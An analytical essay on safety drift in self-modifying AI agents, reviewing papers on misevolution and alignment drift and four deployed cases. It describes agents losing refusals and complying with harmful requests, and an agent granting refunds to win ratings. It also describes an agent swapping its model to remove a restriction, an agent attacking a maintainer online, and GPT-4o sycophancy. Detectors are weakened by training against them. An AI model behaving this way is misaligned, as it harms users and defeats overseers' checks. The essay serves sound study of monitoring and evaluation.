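In an example from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, researchers used AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work, on a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. At first the agent wrote its answer in a single step. Over 20 rounds, AFlow changed this workflow and scored the results on short programming problems from HumanEval. The best workflow asked for three independent answers, then combined them in a further step, which is a sensible way to write better programs.

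The researchers then gave both versions requests for harmful programs from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen. The original refused 36.3% of them and the improved version refused 5.6%. The share of requests that produced a harmful program rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. HumanEval contains no such requests, so its scores could be accurate without leading AFlow to reject the new workflow.

The researchers found that the final step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which could also be the more harmful one. Such a preference could lower the refusal rate considerably. If each of three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, only 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests would end in refusal. Real attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so the effect would normally be smaller and may not account for the whole drop.

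### Memory, training and tools

The workflow is one of four routes to misevolution in the paper. The others are memory, the model's weights and tools.

The largest fall in refusals came from memory. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised its experience as strategies. It refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen requests without these strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced a harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests it received with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced a program that counted as a successful attack.

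The model's weights were the same in both tests, and the strategies came from ordinary software repair. But the tests compared an agent with memory to one without, so they don't show whether the content of the strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long technical text in the prompt would have had a similar effect.

An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success from its memory. Researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. They gave seven models these histories along with a new request. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models took an action that had received good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, none of them did so. In one medical case, an agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

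Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the 71.8% measures how easily a misleading record can influence a model, not how often such records arise. In a smaller test, an agent built up its own record over 100 simulated customer conversations. After every ten conversations, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until the 60th conversation, then abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

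Changes to the weights produced a more gradual decline. The paper tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them, and with AgentGen, which generates simulated environments and planning tasks. All these models scored lower on safety benchmarks after training, even where the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one run of 200 training steps, with safety tested every ten, the decline was cumulative. Some of these models were base models, which have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safe behavior to lose.

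A third system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. Before this training, it refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on phishing links.

In the tool tests, agents did two related jobs. The first was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive. The second used a similar tool where security mattered, such as on an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models and 25 such pairs, the second job ended unsafely 65.5% of the time, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the stored tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. These rates don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse, since an agent writing new code for the second job might make the same mistakes.

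In another test, agents had to decide whether to turn public software projects into tools. The researchers had hidden malicious code in 371 samples, and the best model refused only 7.3% of them. This is a serious weakness, but it requires an attacker to plant the code, so it is not evidence that agents drift without one.

### How far the remedies helped

The researchers tried a simple remedy for each route, but they tested the one for tools only on outside code. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference rather than a rule. For the workflow, they gave the final step an instruction to pay attention to safety.

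| Route and measure | Before | After self-modification | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful programs produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe actions in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful programs produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

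The remedies recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of the loss. Extra safety training for an Absolute Zero model raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. The largest improvement came from telling agents to assess outside code before turning it into a tool. With that instruction, the refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so each model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples.

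Each of these remedies left the agent's memory or workflow in place and added an instruction or further training meant to offset the harm, rather than rejecting the change that had caused it.

### Gains and losses together

Two experiments from 2026 give more evidence that learning from harmless tasks can weaken safety. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, agents in simulated homes and on websites stored only experience from harmless tasks. The researchers tested the household agents with harmful requests every 20 steps. The share of these requests that succeeded rose sharply at first and then levelled off. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

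*SEABench* (2026) measured both capability and safety in agents that changed without retraining their models. Agents that had modified themselves completed 340 of 720 tasks (47.2%), while unmodified agents completed 257 (35.7%). In a larger set of 3,435 attempts per group, safety failures rose from 833 (24.3%) for unmodified agents to 1,105 (32.2%) for modified ones. An operator who looked only at task completion would have adopted nearly all these changes. Most of the risk existed before any self-modification, since the unmodified agents had three quarters as many failures as the modified ones. The benchmark deliberately uses difficult situations, so its rates are not estimates for everyday work.

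An agent may replace its own model while trying to do something else. In tests from September 2026, described in TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the AI security lab Irregular asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving wrong answers. The agent changed the application's model, although nobody had told it to train or install one. The agent ran on the same model, so it also modified itself.

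In another of Irregular's tests, the model was not allowed to discuss certain fictional companies. Users complained that the application refused too many questions, and again the agent changed the model, which removed the restriction. This was an effective response to the complaint, since the request didn't distinguish between mistaken refusals and intended ones. TechRadar gives no figure for how often agents behaved this way, and Irregular had set up the situation deliberately.

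### Faults that survive imperfect tests

Measuring safety too may not be enough, because faults that the measure misses may accumulate. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call this possibility the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They define an aligned system as one that behaves as its developers specified. The hypothesis is that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics.

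Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and in each round 2% of the sound copies develop a fault. A test detects nine in ten of these faults, and the company replaces those copies with sound ones. The test never detects the rest. After 100 rounds, about 18% of the copies have a hidden fault, and after about 350 rounds half do. Over those 350 rounds, the number of copies that fail the test each round falls from 18 to about nine because fewer sound copies remain to develop new faults, so the agents would appear more reliable in the company's records.

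Clymer and colleagues compare alignment to the heat of a warm pot in a cold room. Both are specific arrangements that random change tends to disturb and that take effort to maintain. But the comparison has a flaw, they note, because a fault that no test detects is also a specific arrangement. Random change should disturb that too, so drift in one direction needs some asymmetry.

One possible asymmetry is that a model can be secretly misaligned in many more ways than it can be aligned. For this to cause drift, training must also be able to move from aligned models to secretly misaligned ones without passing through versions that perform noticeably worse. Long training must also tend to end at secretly misaligned models, wherever it started. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims.

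They also simulated 10,000 agents with different rates of drift. When an agent developed a detectable fault, the simulation replaced it with an aligned agent whose traits came from the current population. These replacements selected for agents that drifted slowly, unlike in the example with 1,000 copies. Alignment declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so about as much was lost between rounds 10 and 100 as between rounds 100 and 1,000. When fewer agents drifted slowly at the start, many more hidden faults accumulated before the decline slowed.

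A second simulation covered training against a detector of misalignment. Each time the detector raised an alarm, training made the model slightly more aligned but also made the detector slightly less likely to raise another. Even false alarms weakened the detector. But the model stayed aligned if it had to give up enough capability to evade the detector. The simulated model had only four adjustable numbers, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but can't show how fast real systems drift.

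The experiment with real models was small. Clymer and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B Instruct on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment, then gave it email scenarios in which it could follow the law or protect itself. The model drifted little. When they trained GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which doesn't fit the hypothesis either. They call the results mixed and inconclusive.

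Other evidence is mixed too. Clymer and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless data removed safety behaviour and training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, and its written reasoning still appears mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. They guess that for later systems it will either be wrong or not matter in practice, because drift may be slow enough for developers to keep improving their tests.

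The experiments on misevolution therefore only weakly support the hypothesis, which is about what happens after developers start measuring safety and selecting on imperfect results. An ordinary set of harmful requests revealed the fall in SE-Agent's refusals at once, so the fall was not hidden. It went uncorrected during development because selection used only programming results.

### The Moltbook trilemma

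*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a society of AI agents can't have continuous self-modification, complete isolation and unchanging safety all at once. The paper calls this conflict a trilemma. Moltbook is a social network whose posts come from AI agents.

Their model represents human safety standards as π*, an ideal distribution that gives each possible output the probability it should have. Θ_t is the state of all the agents at round t. The society is isolated if its next state depends on π* only through its present state:

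P(Θ_(t+1) | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_(t+1) | Θ_t).

Each round, the agents generate data and train only on that data. It follows from a standard result in information theory that

I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t).

I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In isolation, the agents can't gain information about human standards. But the sign is "less than or equal to", so this result alone doesn't mean they lose any. Agents can also have information about a standard without behaving in a way that meets it.

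The argument for an actual loss depends on rare behaviour. A safe response with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of never appearing in N samples, so a response that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither the response nor anything similar appears in the training data, its expected probability falls by a fixed fraction, apart from a small correction. The response is then more likely to be absent from the next round, and may eventually disappear.

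Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Training on one kind of text can strengthen a habit in another, and the model doesn't prove that this never happens for safe behaviour. The paper's abstract also claims impossibility, while the formal conclusion is only that isolated self-modification "typically" moves away from the safety standard once parts of the safe behaviour have become rare.

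The model also requires every agent to retrain in every round. A society that kept a frozen copy of its original agents and used it to screen new data could retain its early information about human standards without outside contact. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest regularly comparing the agents with the original model and resetting them if they have moved too far. They also suggest an outside check on new data, fresh real-world data, and removing unsafe entries from memory. They report no tests of these remedies.

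In the paper's experiment, agents based on Qwen3-8B went through 20 rounds of self-modification, using either reinforcement learning or a shared memory. In both cases, a standard method of bypassing a model's safeguards became more effective, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both systems were isolated, so the experiment can't show whether isolation caused the decline. The memory system also falls outside the paper's formal model, in which agents learn by changing their weights.

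The evidence from Moltbook consists of selected conversations. In one, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shared false belief, but agents playing along with a joke could write the same posts. The paper also calls Moltbook open-ended in one place and closed in another, so Moltbook is a doubtful test of a theory about isolated systems.

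### How common drift is without an attacker

*SEABench* and *Your Agent May Misevolve* show that safety can decline when nobody attacks the system, but not how common this is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, treats drift caused by learning from harmless work as a possibility to test. Estimating its frequency would require a representative sample of self-modifying agents and their normal work. The experiments instead used agents and settings chosen by researchers, with safety tests meant to provoke failures, so they can't show how many agents in other settings became safer or stayed the same.

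The survey proposes testing drift separately from attacks. In the drift test, which has no attacker, an agent would learn from ordinary successes, failures and corrections while the safety questions and permissions stayed fixed. Researchers would record the changes the agent considered as well as those it adopted, to help tell whether selection caused any decline.

One proposed measure, Boundary Drift, is the distance between an agent's original decisions on the safety questions and its present ones. Suppose an agent answers 200 questions and the distance is the share of decisions that have changed. If it now complies with 12 requests it used to refuse and refuses 12 it used to accept, its overall refusal rate is the same, but its Boundary Drift is 12%. The measure doesn't show whether the changes are harmful, so someone still has to examine the 24 decisions. The survey that proposes it has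 no results yet.

### Adding safety tests to the acceptance rule

An operator can make safety a condition of selection, like the cap on wrongful refunds. A candidate would have to improve on its tasks without refusing noticeably fewer harmful requests than a frozen reference version. The rule should also limit refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would pass the safety test.

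Such a rule would have caught the change in SE-Agent. Suppose the test has 20 harmful requests and a version must refuse at least 18. If the results are independent, the original agent would pass almost every time, while the version with memory would pass less than once in 1,000 tests. The operator would have had to revise the strategies before adopting them, or knowingly accept the loss.

Rare harms are much harder to rule out than common ones. If an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. An operator can concentrate the tests on dangerous situations, but the results are then a poor guide to how often failures would occur in normal use.

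A constraint also covers only what its tests measure. Testing with harmful coding requests would not have revealed that the customer-service agent had begun to offer refunds for good ratings. That agent changed abruptly, which is a reason to test every memory update, or at least to test often, since a change could affect many customers between widely spaced checks. Once the safety tests help decide which versions survive, they become part of the selection that Clymer and colleagues worry about, so the operator still needs a separate audit.

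The experiments don't show how much a safety constraint would reduce capability. *SEABench* found gains and losses together, but this doesn't show that the same changes caused both, or that a search under a stricter rule would have found no safe improvements. *Your Agent May Misevolve* doesn't answer the question either, because its remedies were meant to repair agents after the change, not to select among alternatives.

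Testing a change only when the agent adopts it can also miss some failures, because a tool may be safe for the job it was written for and unsafe for a later one. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, telephone numbers and other personal details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends scanning each tool before storing it and having a language model check it again before each new use, but does not test this procedure.

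## Drift in deployed systems that was noticed late

Researchers set up most of the agents described so far to measure them. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the people responsible learned of the effects after the changes had reached the public, from users, colleagues or the person harmed. Only the first case concerns an agent's own configuration files. In the other three, developers or a training pipeline made the changes. In all four cases, either nobody was measuring the property that got worse or the tests were too narrow to reveal the loss.

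### An agent with an editable personality

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He had closed the agent's request to add a small speed improvement because the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), a series of four posts, describes his investigation into how the attack happened.

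The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps a language model working on a user's computer and connects it to outside accounts. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Shambaugh points out that the default version includes an invitation for the agent to do so: "This file is yours to evolve." Rathbun's copy also included an instruction to tell the user about any change, which is a weak safeguard because it relies on the agent to report its own edits.

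The public record includes the code submission, the attack, a later apology and the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Shambaugh charted that activity and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a person sending it instructions. The text of SOUL.md is also public, in two nearly identical copies, one from the operator and one from the agent's blog. The operator could also post to that blog, so the copies aren't independent evidence.

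The rest of the agent's history comes from the operator's anonymous, unverified account. The operator called the project a social experiment and claimed that most of their replies were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. In one sentence of the statement, the operator wrote that they told the agent what to say, but they apparently left out the word "not".

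SOUL.md included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the operator couldn't say which model version had introduced or modified some of these lines, but assumed the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

Moltbook offers a possible mechanism. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the network, reports that an agent joins by installing a skill with instructions to add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, the agent's own file of recurring tasks. The agent then fetches instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows them. This doesn't show that Rathbun rewrote its personality as a result.

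Shambaugh thinks many lines in SOUL.md resemble AI writing, while others sound human, including "Your a scientific programming God!" and a reference to the "1st ammendment". The misspelled "ammendment" is in the free-speech entry, one of the two whose origin the operator couldn't explain, so a person may have written at least part of that entry.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The 75% covers both an operator who wrote a combative file and an agent that made its file combative through its own edits, so it does not estimate the probability of drift. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, found the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw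 agent but noted that an operator could easily prompt such behaviour while staying in full control.

The sourcing is also thin. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) includes the word "allegedly", and four of its six reports are Shambaugh's own posts. A fifth is a retraction by the news site Ars Technica, which had attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

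The operator described asking the agent what code it had fixed and reading its blog, but didn't describe any measure of its behaviour. Shambaugh noticed the attack at once, but nobody had noticed when the file changed, so nobody can say how long any drift took. The agent's own reports were of little help. On the day of the attack, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026) presented its conduct as justified and included a plan to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". If the file did drift, the agent remained confident in its conduct. After the criticism began, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and left it running for six more days.

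A dated history of SOUL.md, with the author of each edit, would have settled most of these questions with almost no effort. Shambaugh had asked for that history before the operator came forward. But a history only shows changes to the text, so the operator would also have needed to test the agent's behaviour. The operator could have had 50 simulated maintainers reject the agent's code, once with the default file and once with the current one, and counted the agent's hostile replies. Both runs would need the same model, which matters here because the operator kept switching between models from several companies. Anyone who contributes code routinely faces rejection, so the operator could have thought of this test beforehand.

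### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's models picked up a much less harmful habit, which lasted longer. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics after users complained in November 2025 that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

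Those figures didn't seem alarming, and a large percentage increase in a rare word can mean very little. If "goblin" had appeared in one response in 10,000, a 175% increase would bring it to fewer than three in 10,000. But the increase grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

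The cause was a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the two creature words, and found that the reward tended to favour those with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Even a weak preference can have a large effect over many updates. If each of 100 training updates makes a word 2% more common, the word ends up about seven times as common (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2).

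Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose in nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit further. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention a creature, so the model produces more such answers. Developers reuse some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, and the next version learns the habit from them even if the reward is gone. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

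OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI told its coding agent, Codex, in the prompt not to use the words, which suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model's weights.

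The training reward measured how well an answer fitted the personality. It treated creature words as part of that style, and no other measure penalized them. Users and employees noticed the result. OpenAI's first count in November gave a useful comparison with an earlier version, but OpenAI had no stated rule for how large an increase should prompt an investigation. If mentions of goblins were already concentrated in one personality by then, breaking the count down by personality might have revealed the source four months earlier.

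A more general test would give the old and new models the same prompts and list the words whose frequency had changed most. Testers wouldn't need to suspect a particular word, such as "goblin", in advance, and using the same prompts would rule out changes in what users ask about. The test would only detect habits that show up in particular words. It could miss a model that had learned by the same route to leave out warnings, because there might be no single word to count.

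### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes Anthropic had made to the harness and its settings. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

| Change | In effect | Purpose |
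|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to old sessions |
| Limits on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting, so Anthropic made medium the default. Many users disagreed with this decision. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and after 34 days the company restored it to high.

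The second change was meant to save work when a user returned to an old conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block of it. As Claude kept working, it lost more of the record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Each request also took more computation to process, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

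This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour, which a quick test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, which changed how reasoning was displayed, hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant projects, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

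The third change was an instruction telling the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss on its chosen evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the instruction four days after releasing it.

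Detecting a drop of about 3 points can take several hundred to several thousand tasks, so a narrow set of tests could easily miss it. Chance could also produce such a drop in one of many evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models, though both may have been tested on the same tasks.

The changes were harder to diagnose because they overlapped. They affected different users at different times, so users reported different symptoms. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. The last fault ended on 20 April, nearly seven weeks after the first change.

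Outsiders found some of the evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She reported that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes it identified. It is easy to count how often an agent reads a file before editing it, and a sudden fall in that rate could have given an early warning without anyone grading the agent's work.

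InfoQ also attributes all three problems to a failure of Anthropic's internal evaluations and internal use. That is inaccurate for the first problem, because the tests had shown a small loss from medium effort and Anthropic accepted it. The tests couldn't measure how much users minded. A trial that randomly assigned some users to each effort setting and compared how often they abandoned or repeated a task would have come closer to measuring this.

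To catch the second change, a test would have had to resume an idle session, continue for several turns and check that the program cleared the reasoning only once. The broader evaluations would probably have caught the third, since they showed the drop once Anthropic ran them. As a more general safeguard, Anthropic could have kept a small random group of users on the version from early March. If the group was large enough, all three changes would then have shown up as a difference between that group and everyone else, even before anyone knew the cause.

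Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same version of the program as the public. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually. These steps most directly address the faulty instruction. They would help less with a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity, unless staff or testers happen to leave a session idle that long. Better tests alone also can't settle how much quality a company should give up for speed.

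InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user had written a script to counteract the instructions and found that the results improved. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of an unblinded change is weak evidence.

### An update that people liked in tests

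OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o scored well on nearly every measure the company used, but the new version turned out to be sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

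The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including newer data and different ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model more agreeable. This explanation is an informed guess, since OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

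Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model on mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, though, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them had explicitly identified sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it, although OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns.

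The A/B test was less independent than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added as a reward. If a model learns to get more thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up will record the flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, so the problem was noticed late only in the sense that the update had already launched.

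A direct test of sycophancy would have been fairly simple to write. OpenAI could have asked each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and counted how often the model changed its answer to agree. Running the old and new versions on the same questions would have shown whether the tendency had increased. Catching flattery that doesn't involve a factual answer, such as praise for a reckless plan, would have required a second set of cases with human or model judges.

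After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. For some later updates, it planned an early trial with volunteers to get direct feedback.

### Why people noticed before the measures did

| Case | Who or what made the change | Who noticed | Time until correction |
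|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | The operator, the agent or both | The person it attacked | Unknown |
| Creature words | A training reward and reused outputs | Users and employees | About four months, then a recurrence in GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Code | Developers | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days |
| GPT-4o | Developers, through training | Testers had doubts; users and staff saw it after launch | About five days |

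The times measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the organisations. They also depend partly on how noticeable the change was. Flattery in ChatGPT affected a great many conversations at once, while occasional mentions of goblins gave people little reason to complain.

In each of the three company cases, somebody suspected a problem before any measurement confirmed it. Such suspicions are a poor acceptance rule by themselves, because people also complain when nothing has changed, which was part of Anthropic's difficulty in March. They are more useful for deciding what to measure next. The researcher who had seen a few goblins got the word added to a count, and the count showed an increase. The GPT-4o testers' unease didn't lead to a new test before the launch. Testing for whatever they disliked might have taken a few days, about as long as the release and rollback.

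Organisations could repair the damage much faster when they had kept the old version. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o as soon as it decided to, and Anthropic could undo its settings without understanding all their effects. The creature words were harder to remove because they had already entered the data for another model. The MJ Rathbun operator could have restored the default SOUL.md at any time, but without a history could not recover the file as it was just before the lines in question appeared.

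Nearly all the measures suggested here benefit from hindsight. A test for flattery is obvious after a model has flattered millions of people, but before the launch it was one of many tests that OpenAI might have written, and the company already had researchers working on related problems. Comparing a model with a reference version depends less on guessing the fault in advance, but someone still has to choose which behaviour to compare.

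### The drift that nobody reports

These cases became public because their effects were visible and someone chose to write about them. Three of the main accounts come from the companies that made the mistakes, which have the best access to the evidence but an interest in how the mistakes look. The fourth comes mostly from the person attacked and an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their role. None of the companies has released the data an outsider would need to check its explanation fully.

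Four cases can't show how often drift occurs. Four reports would suggest about eight episodes if people discover and report half of them, but about 400 if they discover and report one in a hundred. The reports can't show which figure is closer, because they don't show how many episodes went undiscovered or unreported.

They also give little information about how many changes went well. OpenAI mentions making five major updates to GPT-4o since launch. Even if the April update was one of the five and the other four were sound, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from below 1% to about 72%. The other four may have had unrecognised faults, and OpenAI published the number only because one update had failed.

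Drift probably goes undiscovered more often where fewer people are watching, though these cases can't confirm it. ChatGPT and Claude Code have enough users for a pattern of complaints to form, but a private agent may have a single operator who reads only its summaries. One user quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work, a loss of quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later. When a self-modifying agent runs unattended, few people see its work, and its later edits may build on a fault no one has noticed.

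An operator can roughly estimate what share of faults its checks miss by planting known faults in a test copy of the agent. If the checks find eight of 20 planted faults, they may well miss more than half of the real ones too. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, and people tend to plant faults they already know how to look for.
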